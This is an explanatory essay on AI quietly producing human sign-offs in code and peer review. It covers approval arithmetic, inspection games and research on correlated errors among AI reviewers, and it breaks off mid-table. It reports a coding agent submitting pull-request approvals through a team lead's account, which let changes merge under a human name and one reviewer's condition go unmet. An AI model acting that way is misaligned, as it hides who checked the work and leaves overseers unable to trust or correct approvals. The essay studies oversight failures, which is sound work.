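# When AI quietly produces human sign-offs: what approvals, code reviews and audits still tell us

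## What a sign-off is for and how a machine comes to produce it

A sign-off is a recorded statement by a named person that they have checked a piece of work and that it may go ahead. Engineers sign off on changes to software, auditors on accounts, and referees on scientific papers. Most people who use the work can't check it themselves, so they depend on the sign-off. AI models can now read code, contracts and manuscripts well enough to do a good part of the checking, so the person who signs can have a model do the check and put their own name to the result. Doing this without telling anyone is undisclosed delegation.

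Software offers the clearest example. A developer proposes changes to a project in a pull request, which others review before the changes are merged into the project's code. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve. GitHub defines an approval as a signal that the changes are ready to merge, and many teams set GitHub to block any merge without approval from someone other than the author. Suppose a reviewer with a long queue pastes a colleague's change into an AI chatbot, asks whether it looks safe, and gets back a few paragraphs ending in yes. The reviewer copies the answer into the comment box and clicks "approve". GitHub records the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time, just as it would if the reviewer had spent an afternoon reading the code carefully.

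A person no longer has to do the copying and clicking either. Coding agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, can work through a developer's own login. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads an engineering team of three. One agent session reviewed colleagues' pull requests, confirmed that the automated tests had passed on the current version, and submitted the approval through Manji's account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting routine bot updates. Each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried signs of an agent's work on the author's side, though the record lists one person as the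 author and another as the approver.

Manji reports that some of the 71 approvals passed on a decision the lead had made, while the lead left others to the agent. Because the lead kept no note of which were which, even the owner of the account cannot now tell who made each decision. That is telling, although the evidence comes from one small company over two weeks and the author ran the agents in question.

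### The jobs of a sign-off

An approval serves three purposes. Other people learn from it that someone competent examined the work and found no reason to stop it. It makes someone answerable if the work fails. It also authorizes the next step, which on GitHub is merging the code.

Some institutions record these separately. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, attach different tags to a proposed change, each defined in the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*. "Signed-off-by" certifies that the signer wrote the code or has the right to pass it on, which is narrower than "sign-off" as used here. "Acked-by" records acceptance, often by the maintainer of the affected part of the kernel. "Reviewed-by" states that the reviewer carried out a technical review, sent any concerns back to the submitter, and knows of no issue that would count against including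 the change. One stated purpose of that tag is to tell maintainers how much review took place. Similarly, United States rules for electronic records in the food and drug field require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" (*Signature manifestations* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations).

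GitHub's approve button authorizes a change but has no field for any conditions the reviewer attaches, so they can get lost. One of the two engineers at Bashi AI approved two agent-built changes on condition that the team first fix a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. The engineer wrote this condition in the text of the review, but GitHub counted two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account with the condition unmet.

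When a reviewer has a model do the check and doesn't disclose it, the sign-off still authorizes the merge, and the person named on it can still formally be called to account. But readers don't get the information they think they are getting. According to the Linux kernel's rules, a "Reviewed-by" tag normally helps a change get accepted when it comes from someone known to understand the subject and review thoroughly. People generally read signatures this way, relying on what they know of the signer's competence and habits. When a model has done the check, that knowledge doesn't help them judge the work. They get a model's opinion instead, without knowing which model gave it or what instructions it had. That opinion may be worth having, but if the team had already run the same model on the same change, the approval repeats a result they already had.

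Holding signers answerable may help keep a sign-off informative, because a person who will take the blame has a reason to read the change, or at least to pick a good model and question its output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. One of its propositions is that reviewers attend more closely when a team keeps responsibility with people. The material is opinion, not observed behaviour, and the incentive works only as far as the signer expects to be held responsible for a bad approval.

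The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by" tags and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. This ensures that a person is answerable for the code, but it cannot guarantee that the person reviewed it, because the submitter's tag looks the same either way.

GitHub has moved the other way. For a long time its AI reviewer, Copilot, could only leave comments. GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* explained that these did not count toward required approvals, so a person still had to approve. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approvals count, as announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Readers can see that a machine gave the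 approval and weigh it accordingly, but there is less accountability because no person has signed.

Code review also has uses that have little to do with the verdict. Agarwal and colleagues list spreading knowledge through a team, training newcomers and keeping people aware of what is changing. Michaela Greiler, a consultant on code review, writes in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* that a team that drops human review has to replace both the checking and the shared understanding that review produced. A reviewer who delegates the check to a model loses these benefits even when the model's verdict is right.

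### Failures that leave the same record

A reviewer can approve work without independent human judgement in three ways: by not looking at it, by looking but following a machine's suggestion, or by having a model do the whole check. People often call all three rubber-stamping, but the term fits best where little or no checking took place. Distinguishing them matters because different evidence is relevant to each.

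Reviewers who don't look are mostly inattentive or overloaded. Automation complacency means watching a system less closely because it is usually right. Approval fatigue means paying less attention as one answers many similar approval requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe it among users of AI agents, who must keep approving prompts for the agent to continue. In code review, Greiler points out that writing a meaningful change used to take longer than reading it, and that agents can reverse this. In the discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one practitioner writes that an engineer facing 200 AI-generated pull requests in a single work cycle is "skimming, not reading". Others say that reviewers relax because AI-written code looks professional. Logs can provide evidence of this failure, since an approval that arrives sooner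 than anyone could have read the change is hard to explain otherwise. Evidence can also come from seeded faults, which are known errors placed among real items to see whether reviewers stop them.

Automation bias is a different weakness, in which people go along with a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A log of reviewing time does little to reveal it, because a reviewer can spend twenty minutes on a change, read every line with the model's summary in mind, and still accept the summary's conclusion. Experiments are better at detecting it, because the experimenter knows the right answer, makes the machine's advice wrong on some items, and compares people who saw the advice with people who did not.

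A busy person who trusts the tool may deliberately delegate the whole check to it. Evidence of who did the checking comes from saved agent sessions, traces in the wording of reviews, and admissions after something has gone wrong. Surveys are weaker evidence because they rely on people to admit what they delegated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 18 respondents (9.0%) described using AI as a first or second reviewer, to sort incoming changes or to check them for consistency. They were describing help they were willing to mention, so the figure doesn't measure hidden delegation. Other evidence concerns how many faults an AI reviewer finds and whether it misses the same ones as the AI that wrote the work.

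The line between a machine-produced sign-off and ordinary assistance is blurred. At Bashi AI, the engineer who set the condition also uses review agents, which read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then reads their findings and the exact text, checks the findings against real data, and decides whether to post. This human check has some substance, but Manji fairly warns that a person who validates an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed.

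Two rates help to compare these cases: the catch rate, which is the share of faulty items that a check stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that it stops. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. Someone who approves everything unread scores zero on both. A reviewer who delegates to a model inherits its two rates, and a good model may well be a better filter than a tired colleague. Undisclosed delegation is a problem even then, because other people will count one check as two, or treat a machine's check as a person's, and plan their own precautions around the mistake.

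Outcomes alone do not distinguish failed sign-offs from honest ones. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. It notes that when reviewers approve most AI outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial.

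### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised this worry about the control rooms of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. A better machine leaves the operator less prepared to step in, because skills fade without use and the operator no longer has a running sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour, and she added that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but "people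 can write down numbers without noticing what they are", she wrote. More fundamentally, she called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer has the job because human judgement is not up to it, since the monitor then has no good basis for overruling the computer.

Not all of this carries over to code review, because her operators had to judge a live process in seconds or minutes, while a code reviewer can take a day, run the program and try to break it. A check that is "impossible" in a control room may only be tedious at a desk. But her operators had to write the log themselves, whereas the reviewer at Bashi AI's gate could be a program using the lead's login.

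### What the signature adds

If we have the result of an AI check on a piece of work, a person's signature adds only what we can learn from the reviewer's verdict beyond what we learn from the AI's. Asking whether a human was "in the loop" doesn't help us determine this, because for records like these the answer is always yes.

We can test whether a human reviewer adds anything to a model's verdict by taking all the changes the model passed and finding out later which were faulty. If the changes the reviewer stopped turn out faulty no more often than those the reviewer approved, the human verdict added no information about faults. If the reviewer copied the model's verdict, there will be no disagreements to examine. How much a reviewer adds depends on how many faults they catch that the model misses, so a reviewer who catches fewer faults overall than the model can still add a good deal,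 and a skilled one can add very little.

Practitioners seem to want this kind of independence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 of them about how they judge AI-written pull requests. They said that before approving, they give more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations, though they may not do so when they are busy.

The two engineers at Bashi AI gave Manji more concrete accounts. One reviewed an agent-built change that had passed its automated tests, ran the tests again locally, and saw one fail in three of five runs. It had passed "by luck", and the team fixed it before merging. The same engineer said that approving a change again after a routine update that didn't alter its content took almost no effort and added little. The other engineer said reviews mattered when they involved trying the code against something outside the change, such as extreme input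 values, but added little when the engineer "read the diff on its own, like a model would". Two people answering their own manager can't establish how often review adds something, but neither said that rereading the code was what made it useful.

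## How much an approval can tell: the arithmetic

How far an approval should reassure anyone depends on how much of the work was faulty to begin with, and on the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the three. Write b for the base rate (the share of faulty items among everything submitted), c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. The chance that an approved item is faulty is then

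b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are faulty and get through, and the bottom is the share of all items that get through. Doctors use the same calculation to work out how much a negative test should reassure a patient. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* sets it out, using "sensitivity" for the catch rate and "specificity" for the share of healthy people the test clears.

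If a reviewer approves everything unread, c and f are both zero and the formula returns b, so the approval doesn't change the risk. The same is true whenever c and f are equal. A reviewer who sends back three in ten changes at random stops 30% of the faulty changes and 30% of the sound ones, so the changes they approve are as risky as before, even though the reviewer looks strict.

Suppose developers on a large project submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty (the numbers are made up). Each developer first runs an AI reviewer, which stops 80% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. That leaves 20 faulty changes and 855 sound ones, so the share that is faulty falls from 10% to 2.3%.

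The base rate matters as much as the tool. If 200 of the 1,000 changes had been faulty, the same AI would have approved 40 of them along with 760 sound ones, so 5.0% of its approvals would have been faulty. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives a real example. People whom a screening test had cleared of at-risk drinking still had a 2% chance of being at-risk drinkers where one in ten people in the population were, and a 4% chance where one in five were.

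### What a second check adds

A reviewer now has to sign off on the 875 changes that the AI passed. The result depends on what the reviewer does with them.

| Second check | Faulty changes left | Sound changes left | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without reading | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| The author's model again, with identical errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Half the reviewers read, half use the author's model | 14 | 834 | 1.7% |
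| A person reads, catching 60% with 5% false alarms | 8 | 812 | 1.0% |
| A different model, catching 80% with 5% false alarms | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |

The last two rows assume that the second checker's errors are independent of the first AI's. In every row the file shows two checks. A reader who assumes that a person reviewed each change will expect 8 faulty changes to have got through. If the reviewers all passed the work to the same model the author used, the true number is 20, and the 12 additional faulty changes are the harm done by hidden delegation.

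The different model does better than the person here, so the arithmetic doesn't favour humans as such. A second check is worth having if its error rates are known and it misses different things from the first. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on limiting how much material institutions take in for review, is more sceptical of using AI to verify AI. It argues that the verifier also makes errors and so needs verifying too, and that a person who approves work because an unverified verifier passed it certifies something nobody has reviewed. This is right about a model whose error rates nobody has measured. Once someone has measured them, the model's approval supports a definite conclusion about the work, as a person's would. Naito's warning is stronger in fields such as patent examination and peer review, where no mechanical test settles who was right and error rates are hard to measure.

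Two checkers are independent if, among the faulty changes, the second is no more likely to miss the ones that the first missed, and the same holds for false alarms on the sound changes. Frequent agreement doesn't rule out independence, because two good checkers will usually agree by both being right. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the usual way independence fails, which is that the second test has a lower catch rate among the cases that the first test has cleared. That lower rate is the relevant one for a second reviewer, who sees only changes that the first has cleared.

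So a reviewer's overall catch rate can mislead. Suppose one reviewer would catch 60 of the original 100 faulty changes, but the AI already stops 56 of those 60. This reviewer finds only 4 of the 20 that the AI misses, and the share of faulty changes falls from 2.3% to 1.9%. Another reviewer would catch only 30 of the 100, but knows a part of the system that the AI handles badly, and finds 15 of the 20. That brings the share down to 0.6%. The second reviewer catches half as many faulty changes overall, but their verdict adds far more information. Medical statisticians have a similar measure, the incremental value of a second test. In simulations, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* found that this value was generally lower when the model allowed for dependence between the two tests. The next section covers measurements of how much real AI models'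 errors overlap.

The independent reader in the table stops 12 faulty changes but also holds up about 43 sound ones. A reviewer who copies the verdict of the author's model holds up no sound changes. That reviewer adds nothing, but will look better on a chart of how quickly reviewers clear their queues.

The table generously treats the reader's 60% as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), on systems that stop an AI agent and ask a person for permission, argues that past the reviewer's capacity, each extra request uses up attention that a dangerous action will later need. In Naito's inequality, the number of items times the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. If the project has enough hours to read only half of the 875 changes properly and approves the rest anyway, 1.7% of what it merges will be faulty, the same as if half the reviewers had secretly used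 the author's model.

### When reading pays the reviewer

Whether reviewers read depends partly on what they stand to gain. Leaving aside pride in the work, and any wish to learn from it, reading a change is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

chance of a fault × chance that reading catches it × reviewer's own loss from missing it > cost of reading

Suppose reading a change takes an hour and catches 60% of faults. With no AI check beforehand, 10% of changes are faulty, and reading is worthwhile if missing a fault would set the reviewer back the equivalent of at least 17 hours or so. If an AI check has already caught 80% of the faults, the chance that a change is faulty falls to 2.3%, and the threshold rises to about 73 hours. If the AI catches 95%, the threshold is nearly 290 hours. As the AI improves, the reviewer has less reason to read, even though they are as able as before to find the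 remaining faults.

To some extent this is as it should be, since there is less point in reading work that is almost always sound. But the reviewer weighs only their own loss. Suppose a fault that gets through takes the company 200 hours to repair, while the embarrassment and lost weekends are as bad for the reviewer as 40 hours of work. On a change that the 80% AI has passed, an hour's reading saves the company about 2.7 hours on average and the reviewer about half an hour, so it is worth doing for the company but not for the reviewer.

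A second human reviewer can further weaken the first reviewer's incentive to read the change. If a colleague who catches 60% of faults will look at the change afterwards, a fault that the first reviewer misses has only a 40% chance of getting through, so the loss that would justify reading rises from 73 hours to about 180. When both reviewers reason this way about each other, they both sign without reading the change.

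Reviewers could always approve a change without reading it, but a bare approval of a long and difficult change looks suspicious. A model can supply a page of specific comments within a minute. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models this for academic peer review. Each potential reviewer can decline the invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Accepting has a cost either way. A reviewer who reads the paper earns a reward for appearing to have done the job. One who submits an AI report earns a fraction of that reward, and the fraction grows as AI reports become more plausible.

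In an invented example, accepting a review takes 2 units of effort and the full reward is worth 5. While AI reports look less than 40% as good as real ones, the reward for faking a review is worth less than the effort of accepting it. The only people who accept are therefore those for whom reading takes less than 3 units, and all of them read. At 40%, the reward for faking equals the effort of accepting, and in the model everyone who used to decline now accepts and fakes. The journal has more reviewers, and the share who read drops suddenly, though the number who read is unchanged. That number falls as AI reports improve further. At 80%, faking gives a net gain of 2, and only people for whom reading takes less than 1 unit still read.

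Hakobyan treats a faked report as pure noise. This is a harsher assumption than in the software example, where a delegated check repeats a result that had some value the first time. The model also assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection when they decide, so we can't use it to learn whether detection would deter them.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result for workers in general. Their worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI and check the output, or hand it over unchecked. The worker's gain from checking has the same form as the condition above: the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error, times what the worker gains by redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work handed over, the best choice is all or nothing, and a small change in the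 worker's ability or in the AI can switch it from one to the other. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster the more the worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switch is gradual.

Their illustrative figures show how a better AI can make work worse. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. A worker who is bad at checking AI output loses 1.4 units by handing the task over (ten percentage points of 14), and will hand it over if that saves more than 1.4 units of effort. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by handing the task over. Someone who would save 1 unit of effort used to do the task personally but now hands it over, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

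The effect disappears once the AI outperforms the worker, because handing the work to the AI then raises the success rate. This conclusion is too optimistic for a second review, because a model can be better than the human reviewer overall and still repeat the first check's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues show how real data could supply the model's quantities, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases alone and with an AI's help. The clinician was right on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 14. They infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. That figure depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI, and they rightly present it as a demonstration of method.

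### Penalties and the inspection game

Punishing careless work more heavily may not reduce it. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this argument about penalties using the example of speeding drivers and police. Drivers weigh the fine against the chance that police are on the road, and police adjust their patrols to the amount of speeding. If a higher fine makes people slow down, the police cut patrols, and then people speed up again. When both sides have adjusted fully, there is as much speeding as before and less policing.

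*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives a simple version of this inspection game that carries over to reviews. An author gains 5 points by submitting careless work, and loses 6 if the reviewer reads it. The reviewer loses 5 points by reading, and gains 10 if the work turns out to be careless. If more than half of the work is careless, the reviewer gains on average by reading, so the reviewer reads everything and authors take more care. Below half, the reviewer stops reading and authors get careless again. The only stable point is where half of the work is careless (the reviewer's loss from reading divided by the reward for a find) and the reviewer reads 83% of all work (the author's gain divided by the penalty). If the author's penalty rises from 6 to 25, the reviewer reads only 20% of the work at the stable point,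 but half of it is still careless, because the penalty doesn't change what the reviewer gains or loses by reading.

A ban on undisclosed delegation sets up the same game one level higher. Now the reviewer is tempted to delegate the work secretly, and a manager or editor decides how often to investigate. In theory, a harsher penalty would not change the amount of hidden delegation, but would lead managers to investigate less.

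People who play this game for money only partly follow the theory. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play it in a computer laboratory, with the payoffs just given and real theft between players as the crime. Higher punishment reduced inspection, but by less than the theory predicts. It reduced theft by more than it reduced inspection, although the theory predicts that theft would stay at 50%. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) instead raised the inspectors' incentives, in a game with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspection rose, which it does not predict.

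For sign-offs, this makes it better to change the reviewer's incentives than the author's. In theory, rewarding reviewers for the faults they find should reduce careless work, and stronger rewards for inspectors did reduce theft in the laboratory. Penalties on authors work only to the extent that people fail to reason the game through, though the experiments suggest that they usually do fail. Other versions of the game give different results. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied one in which standard theory predicts that fines deter, and in its experiment they did.

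In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco objected that Tsebelis was wrong to model a single encounter, because the two sides meet repeatedly. This objection has some force for code review, where the same few people review each other for years and can build a reputation for care or carelessness.

The formula is also a poor guide to how trained AI models behave. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the inspection game to two language models, one that writes code and one that decides whether to challenge it. They point out that the balance point is unstable when both sides learn gradually, so the models may never settle there. When a controller kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, the share of the writer's answers that were wrong fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. Each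 figure comes from a single training run. On a separate set of coding problems, the writer trained with adjusted rewards had a lower error rate partly because it declined to answer much more often.

In a result by the economist David Rahman, an employer keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation to see whether the monitor reports it. This could work for the reviewer because adding 45 seeded faults to the 875 changes would raise the share of faulty ones from 2.3% to about 7%, and the reviewer would always be told about a seeded fault they had missed.

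### When a signature works unread

The penalty paradox depends on the reviewer being free to stop reading when it is no longer worthwhile. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and can commit in advance to a random pattern. The other side then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. In the example above, if the project committed to reading slightly more than 20% of changes, chosen at random, the 25-point penalty would leave careless authors worse off on average. Authors would then take care even though most signatures would be on changes nobody had read. Heavier penalties help here because they let the project read fewer changes without encouraging careless work.

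This assumes that a reader always notices careless work. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a term for how efficient inspection is. As a rough calculation, if readers catch 60% of careless work, the project has to read a third of its changes to get the same deterrent effect. If half of those readers hand the job to the model that the author has already used, the catch rate for careless work that the model passed falls to 30%, and the project has to assign readers to two thirds of its changes. If all the readers do this, assigned reading won't deter anyone who knows about it, however much of it there is.

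Authors respond to what they expect, though, so requiring a signature can deter carelessness for a while after reviewers stop reading. Suppose authors who expect a review submit 50 faulty changes instead of 100. After the AI check, 10 faulty changes remain among roughly 900 sound ones, or 1.1%, which is almost as good as if a person had read everything. We still can't use the approvals to tell which changes are faulty, because the whole improvement comes from the authors.

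The expectation of review helps only with faults that an author could have avoided by taking more care. A coding agent does not work harder because a respected engineer will sign off, although the person running it might check its output more closely first. The effect also depends on authors believing that someone reads their changes. An outside contributor to a famous project may believe for years that someone there reads every line, but on a team of three, like the one at Bashi AI, people soon learn who does.

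## Whether AI reviewers miss the same faults as AI authors

The invented project with 1,000 changes assumed that an AI reviewer caught 80% of the faults and that a second model's mistakes were independent of the first's. Researchers who measured real models found that on hard cases AI reviewers often catch well under 80%, and that different models make the same mistakes much more often than independent reviewers would.

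### How many faults AI reviewers catch

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had 90 code changes reviewed by three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models: Opus, the strongest, and the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku. AI agents had written the changes to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but by stricter tests and a later recheck, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests.

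At the high effort setting, which lets a model do more work before it answers, Opus caught 30 of the 55 wrong changes (55%) and stopped 2 of the 35 sound ones (6%). Sonnet caught 28 wrong changes and stopped 3 sound ones, while Haiku caught 27 and stopped 4. About one in six Django changes that pass the standard tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, a review by Opus lowers the share of faulty changes among those accepted from 16.7% to 8.8%. A review costs about 12 cents, which is good value, but nearly half of the faulty changes still get through.

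Like faults that reach a second reviewer, these had already got past one set of tests, so the models would presumably do better on a mix that included obvious mistakes. Some approvals counted as misses may also have been reasonable. A Claude model later judged that for 32 of the 55 faults, the original problem report didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. In every setting, the reviewers did best where the report clearly did require it, though there were only six such changes.

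Models can do better when someone tells them what kind of fault to look for, even in their own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code with security holes that a mathematical solver had proved to be real, and asked the model that wrote each piece to review it for security. The models flagged 70 of the 89 (79%), so they recognised many faults in review that they had failed to avoid when writing. Because every piece was vulnerable, the test did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

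Few tests give people and models the same items, and the best known is now dated. Between 2022 and 2024, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University made three faulty versions of a paper, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution, and put them through the normal review process at a leading AI conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only one of the 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. According to Shah's slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), GPT-4, then a leading model, found one of the three errors consistently, found another only sometimes and with steering, and never found the third.

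This is one paper in one field, and Shah lists generalizability as an important limitation, but the human reviewers still did poorly. Most of them apparently didn't comment on the faulty part, according to a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah (Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*). This suggests many never checked it, which is a different problem from checking it and getting it wrong.

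Later test sets are larger. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and an error inserted into it. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) found that models varied widely in how well they spotted such errors, so a journal can't assume that one AI reviewer's catch rate applies to another.

People also miss faults that are easy for software to find. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools, checked 4,841 of the papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It found at least 100 made-up citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That's fair, but readers who trust the review process probably assume somebody looked at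 the references.

### Measuring shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It leaves out questions that either model got right, because good reviewers often agree when both are right. In one data set, HELM, which covers 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set from the company HuggingFace, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

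Random picking is a low baseline for how often independent test-takers would choose the same wrong answer, because people who write tests choose wrong answers that look right, and humans would fall for the same ones. But shared mistakes do the same harm in review whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Graders therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

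Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they have gone half of the way from 82% to 100%, and they score 0.5. In general the score is

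(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues refine this older measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that a model assigns to each option, not just its first choice. They call the result CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with capability, even between models from different developers. More capable models make fewer mistakes but share more of those they make, so they may not be better checks on each other.

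Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91–93% of them. The correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they were identical, averaged 0.56. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula, n / [1 + (n − 1)r], converts n judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges, which for these three is about 1.4. Using models from different companies didn't seem to help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three versions of Google's Gemini.

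Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When three models that are each right more than 90% of the time all reject the official answer, the official answer is sometimes wrong. These models make so few errors that a handful of bad labels could noticeably raise the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation. Adding wrong labels also made little difference, but the result they report is for weaker judges, which make many more mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between general language models and specialised grading models, but its data couldn't separate the effects of similar training from those of unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

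### What the overlap does to a second check

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how many faults get past two reviewers. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of faults that each one misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share of

m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

In the invented project, each model misses 20% of the 100 faulty changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 4, half the 8 that would remain after an independent human reader who catches 60% of what the first model missed. With a correlation of 0.25, both models miss the same 8, as many as with the human reader. With a correlation of 0.56, they both miss 13, so the second model catches only 7 of the 20 faulty changes that reach it and does clearly worse than the human reader. If false alarms stay the same, 1.6% of merged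 changes are then faulty, compared with 0.5% when errors are independent. The 0.56 figure comes from comparing pairs of answers, not from reviewing code, so real code reviewers may do better or worse.

The comparison also assumes that the human reader's misses are independent of the first model's. These studies don't test that assumption, because they all compare models with other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. People's errors seem to vary more, at least in forecasting. This gives some reason to expect a human reviewer to find things that a model misses, as long as the person does the judging instead of passing it to another model.

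### When the reviewer is the author's own model

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI tools often review code written by models from the same provider. A reviewer who secretly delegates to AI may do the same without knowing it, because everyone on the team uses the same chatbot.

Models used as judges tend to favour output from models like themselves. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which judges could recognise output from related models, and favoured it even when human raters considered the alternatives equally good. Goel and colleagues found that the preference extends to any model that makes similar mistakes. Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because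 accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

A model is also a weaker judge of answers it couldn't have fixed itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked a model to choose between two answers from a smaller model, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The judging model chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair a flawed answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it needed the feedback to do so. Guessing would have given 50%. An author's faults often come from not knowing better, and the same model will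 tend to be worse at catching those faults as a reviewer.

Even so, a second pass by the same model can help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

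| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
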